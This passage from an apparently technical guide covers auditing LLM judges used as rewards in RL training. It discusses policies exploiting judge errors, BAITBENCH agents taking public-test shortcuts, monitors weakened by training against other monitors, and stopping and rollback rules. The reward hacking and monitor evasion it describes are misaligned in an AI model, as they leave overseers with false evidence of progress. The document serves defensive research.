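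All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of early responses to these problems, compared with 61% to 67% on easy ones. When fewer responses in a group earn a reward, GRPO gives each of them a larger advantage, which was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference, but an audit should include prompts that the policy usually fails.

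The evidence comes from one small policy, and the researchers planted patterns they already knew about. Their judges also had reference answers. A judge without a reference answer will accept many ordinary mistakes, as Wang's did, so judges should be tested on those mistakes first.

### Ranking responses to the same prompt

A judge's scores can also correlate well with true quality overall even when the judge chooses badly among responses to a single prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores.

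The first figure is higher because some prompts get better responses than others, and the judge's scores reflected this. These differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the reference scores. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt's group of responses, so differences between prompts contribute nothing to training.

Landesberg measures the practical effect by recovery, which is how much of the possible gain over a random choice the judge achieves. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, which averages 0.74, so its recovery is zero. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. The table gives the results for five other judges on up to 500 prompts.

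| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of pairs. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on a separate set of pairs. But in a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

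Isotonic calibration didn't help either. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected, since a curve that only rises can't reverse the order of two responses.

The choice of test responses also affects the overall correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, it rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original four responses. A small pilot with 24 prompts used several responses from the same model, which is closer to what happens in training. Recovery was only 2.2% there, despite an overall correlation of 0.70.

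Larger groups make the task harder still. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound result from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with a single alternative. Some drop is inevitable because a judge that gets each comparison right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will prefer the sound result to all five alternatives only 33% of the time.

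Landesberg studied selection with fixed judges and did not run any reinforcement learning. A weak correlation within prompts would make training less efficient, but it can't be used to predict whether a policy will find an exploit. An audit needs to measure this correlation and also run the test by type.

### Judges and labels to hold back

Developers have to choose whether each judge will contribute to the reward or check the results. A judge used in the reward can't be an independent check, because training favours responses it scores highly, whether or not they are better. The same applies to labelled answers. Adding a small share of them to the reward can stabilise training, but the developer then needs different labelled answers to measure the result.

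When judges' errors overlap, a developer loses little by keeping some of them out of the reward. At the average correlation that Kohli measured, holding back two of five judges would reduce the effective number of judges in the reward by only about 0.27. The best judges to hold back are those that use different evidence from the training judges, such as a script that runs code when the training judges only read it.

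A judge that is not used in the reward may still become less accurate during training. Wong and colleagues' policies learned to exploit one judge's mistakes, and the same exploits fooled three other judges. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a preliminary study from Aether Research with one small policy, found that training against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a separate probe, and that training against the probe sometimes weakened the monitor. Developers should therefore check judges kept out of the reward against labelled answers throughout training.

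The same argument applies to a policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show the chain of thought to its graders.

Labelled answers can also become less useful when they are reused. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), each with a true accuracy of 60%, on 400 labelled prompts each and keeps the one that scores best. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the winner would appear about 4.6 points better than it is. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts usually reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A developer should therefore monitor training with one set of labels and save another for the final decision.

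### Why agreement is weak assurance

Afrin and Shihab proved that an error shared by several judges can't be detected from their scores alone, and recent comparisons with human labels show that this problem occurs in practice. Agreement among judges is therefore not a safe substitute for labels, even when labels are scarce.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three kinds of data-modelling task, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 runs involved reward hacking. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs.

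People also labelled 31 cases, which the researchers chose mainly from the difficult ones. Excluding unclear verdicts, the two judges agreed on 23 of these, and the human label matched theirs in 18 (78%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 90%. The sample isn't representative of the 1,258 runs, so it doesn't give the judges' overall accuracy. But it does show that their agreement can be much less reliable on difficult cases, where developers most need help.

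Two judges may also agree often because both give the same verdict on most runs. On the tasks whose data contained no real pattern to learn, one judge classed only 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and the other 21.0%. Two judges who gave verdicts at random at those rates would agree 72% of the time. The actual agreement was 86.4%, so Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52.

The hidden test is a better source of evidence. In classification runs that the judges labelled as reward hacking, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.5 points in other runs. Prasad and colleagues caution that this doesn't independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges saw the hidden scores. A developer who wants to use this gap to test a judge should keep the hidden scores out of the judge's prompt.

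A judge can be highly confident in an error that other judges also make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judge made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them. On health questions, the three models repeated another judge's errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Sending only uncertain cases to a second judge would miss the confident errors, and even sending all 84 to the three models would have corrected few of them.

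### Signals to watch during training

No single measurement covers every kind of exploitation found so far, so a developer should follow several.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward against accuracy on held-back labels | A rising reward with flat or falling accuracy | Losses in a small category |
| Accuracy by category | Losses in the categories tested | Losses in categories that nobody thought to test |
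| Refusals of questions the policy used to answer correctly | Answers lost through false rejections | Confident wrong answers |
| Length and format | Padding, stock phrases and empty answers | Mistakes in ordinary-looking answers |
| Score from a held-back judge | Exploits that fool only the training judges | Mistakes that all the judges share |

The first comparison should use new prompts and the kind of output users will see, because accuracy on sampled training responses can be misleading, as it was in Wang's study.

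Small categories need their own test sets. Questions about former states made up 2.3% of Yue and Vance's training data, so a random sample of 400 training prompts would contain about nine. If the policy stopped answering any of them, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2.3 percentage points, about one standard error. The same loss would be obvious on a separate test set of 50 questions about former states that the policy had answered correctly before training.

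Exploitation can make responses shorter or longer. Lyu and colleagues' runs finished in 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the responses, compared with 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, while Eisenstein and colleagues' policies doubled the length of their summaries. But a change in length isn't proof of exploitation, since shorter answers can also be better. Tracking length would probably not have revealed the ordinary-looking mistakes that Wang's judges accepted.

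Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal, the self-internalization gap, calculated from the policy's log-probabilities instead of a judge's verdicts. The gap tracked quality as measured by a reference panel and showed when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving. But the panel also consisted of language models, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it shared some of the training judges' mistakes.

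### When to stop, roll back or replace a judge

A developer should set the stopping rules before training, when there is no high reward to protect. Lyu and colleagues' definition of exploitation could serve as a model. Every 10 steps, their policy answered each of 100 held-out problems twice, and they measured the share of outputs that matched a known pattern, were wrong, and passed the judge. They considered exploitation to have begun if this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two checks in a row. For a share near 5%, the standard error with 200 independent outputs is about 1.5 points, so chance alone would rarely trigger the rule.

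The rule can only detect patterns on the list. A broader version would count every wrong answer the judge accepts, and would use a larger sample because that share starts higher and varies more.

If reward rises while held-back accuracy falls at two consecutive checks, the developer should stop training and return to a checkpoint from before the decline. The model may already have begun learning the exploit by the last checkpoint that passed, so it is safer to go back one or two checks further. Checks must also be frequent enough to catch exploitation early. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, about two-thirds of the way to the predicted step, so a first check at step 100 would have come too late.

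When reward rises but accuracy stays flat, the developer should pause and label some of the newly accepted responses. If more of them are wrong than at the start, the judge is failing even though accuracy hasn't fallen. If not, the training recipe may be too weak, and a short run with a reward for correct answers can test this, as Wang's did.

If refusals rise sharply within one category, the developer should roll back the model even if average accuracy is steady. Before resuming training, the developer should check the judge's verdicts on correct answers in that category, since even a few wrong rejections can cause the refusals.

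Rolling back without changing the reward will probably lead to the same exploit again. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs and blocked a pattern other than the original exploit, the policy found the original exploit again. Blocking the exploit itself gained little time, so it is better to fix the cause by giving the judge a reference answer, having it solve the problem before grading, or replacing the judge.

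The developer should then audit the new judge on responses from the current policy, whose behaviour may have changed since the first audit. If the new judge had been held back as a check, it can no longer serve that purpose, and the developer needs to find another before training resumes.
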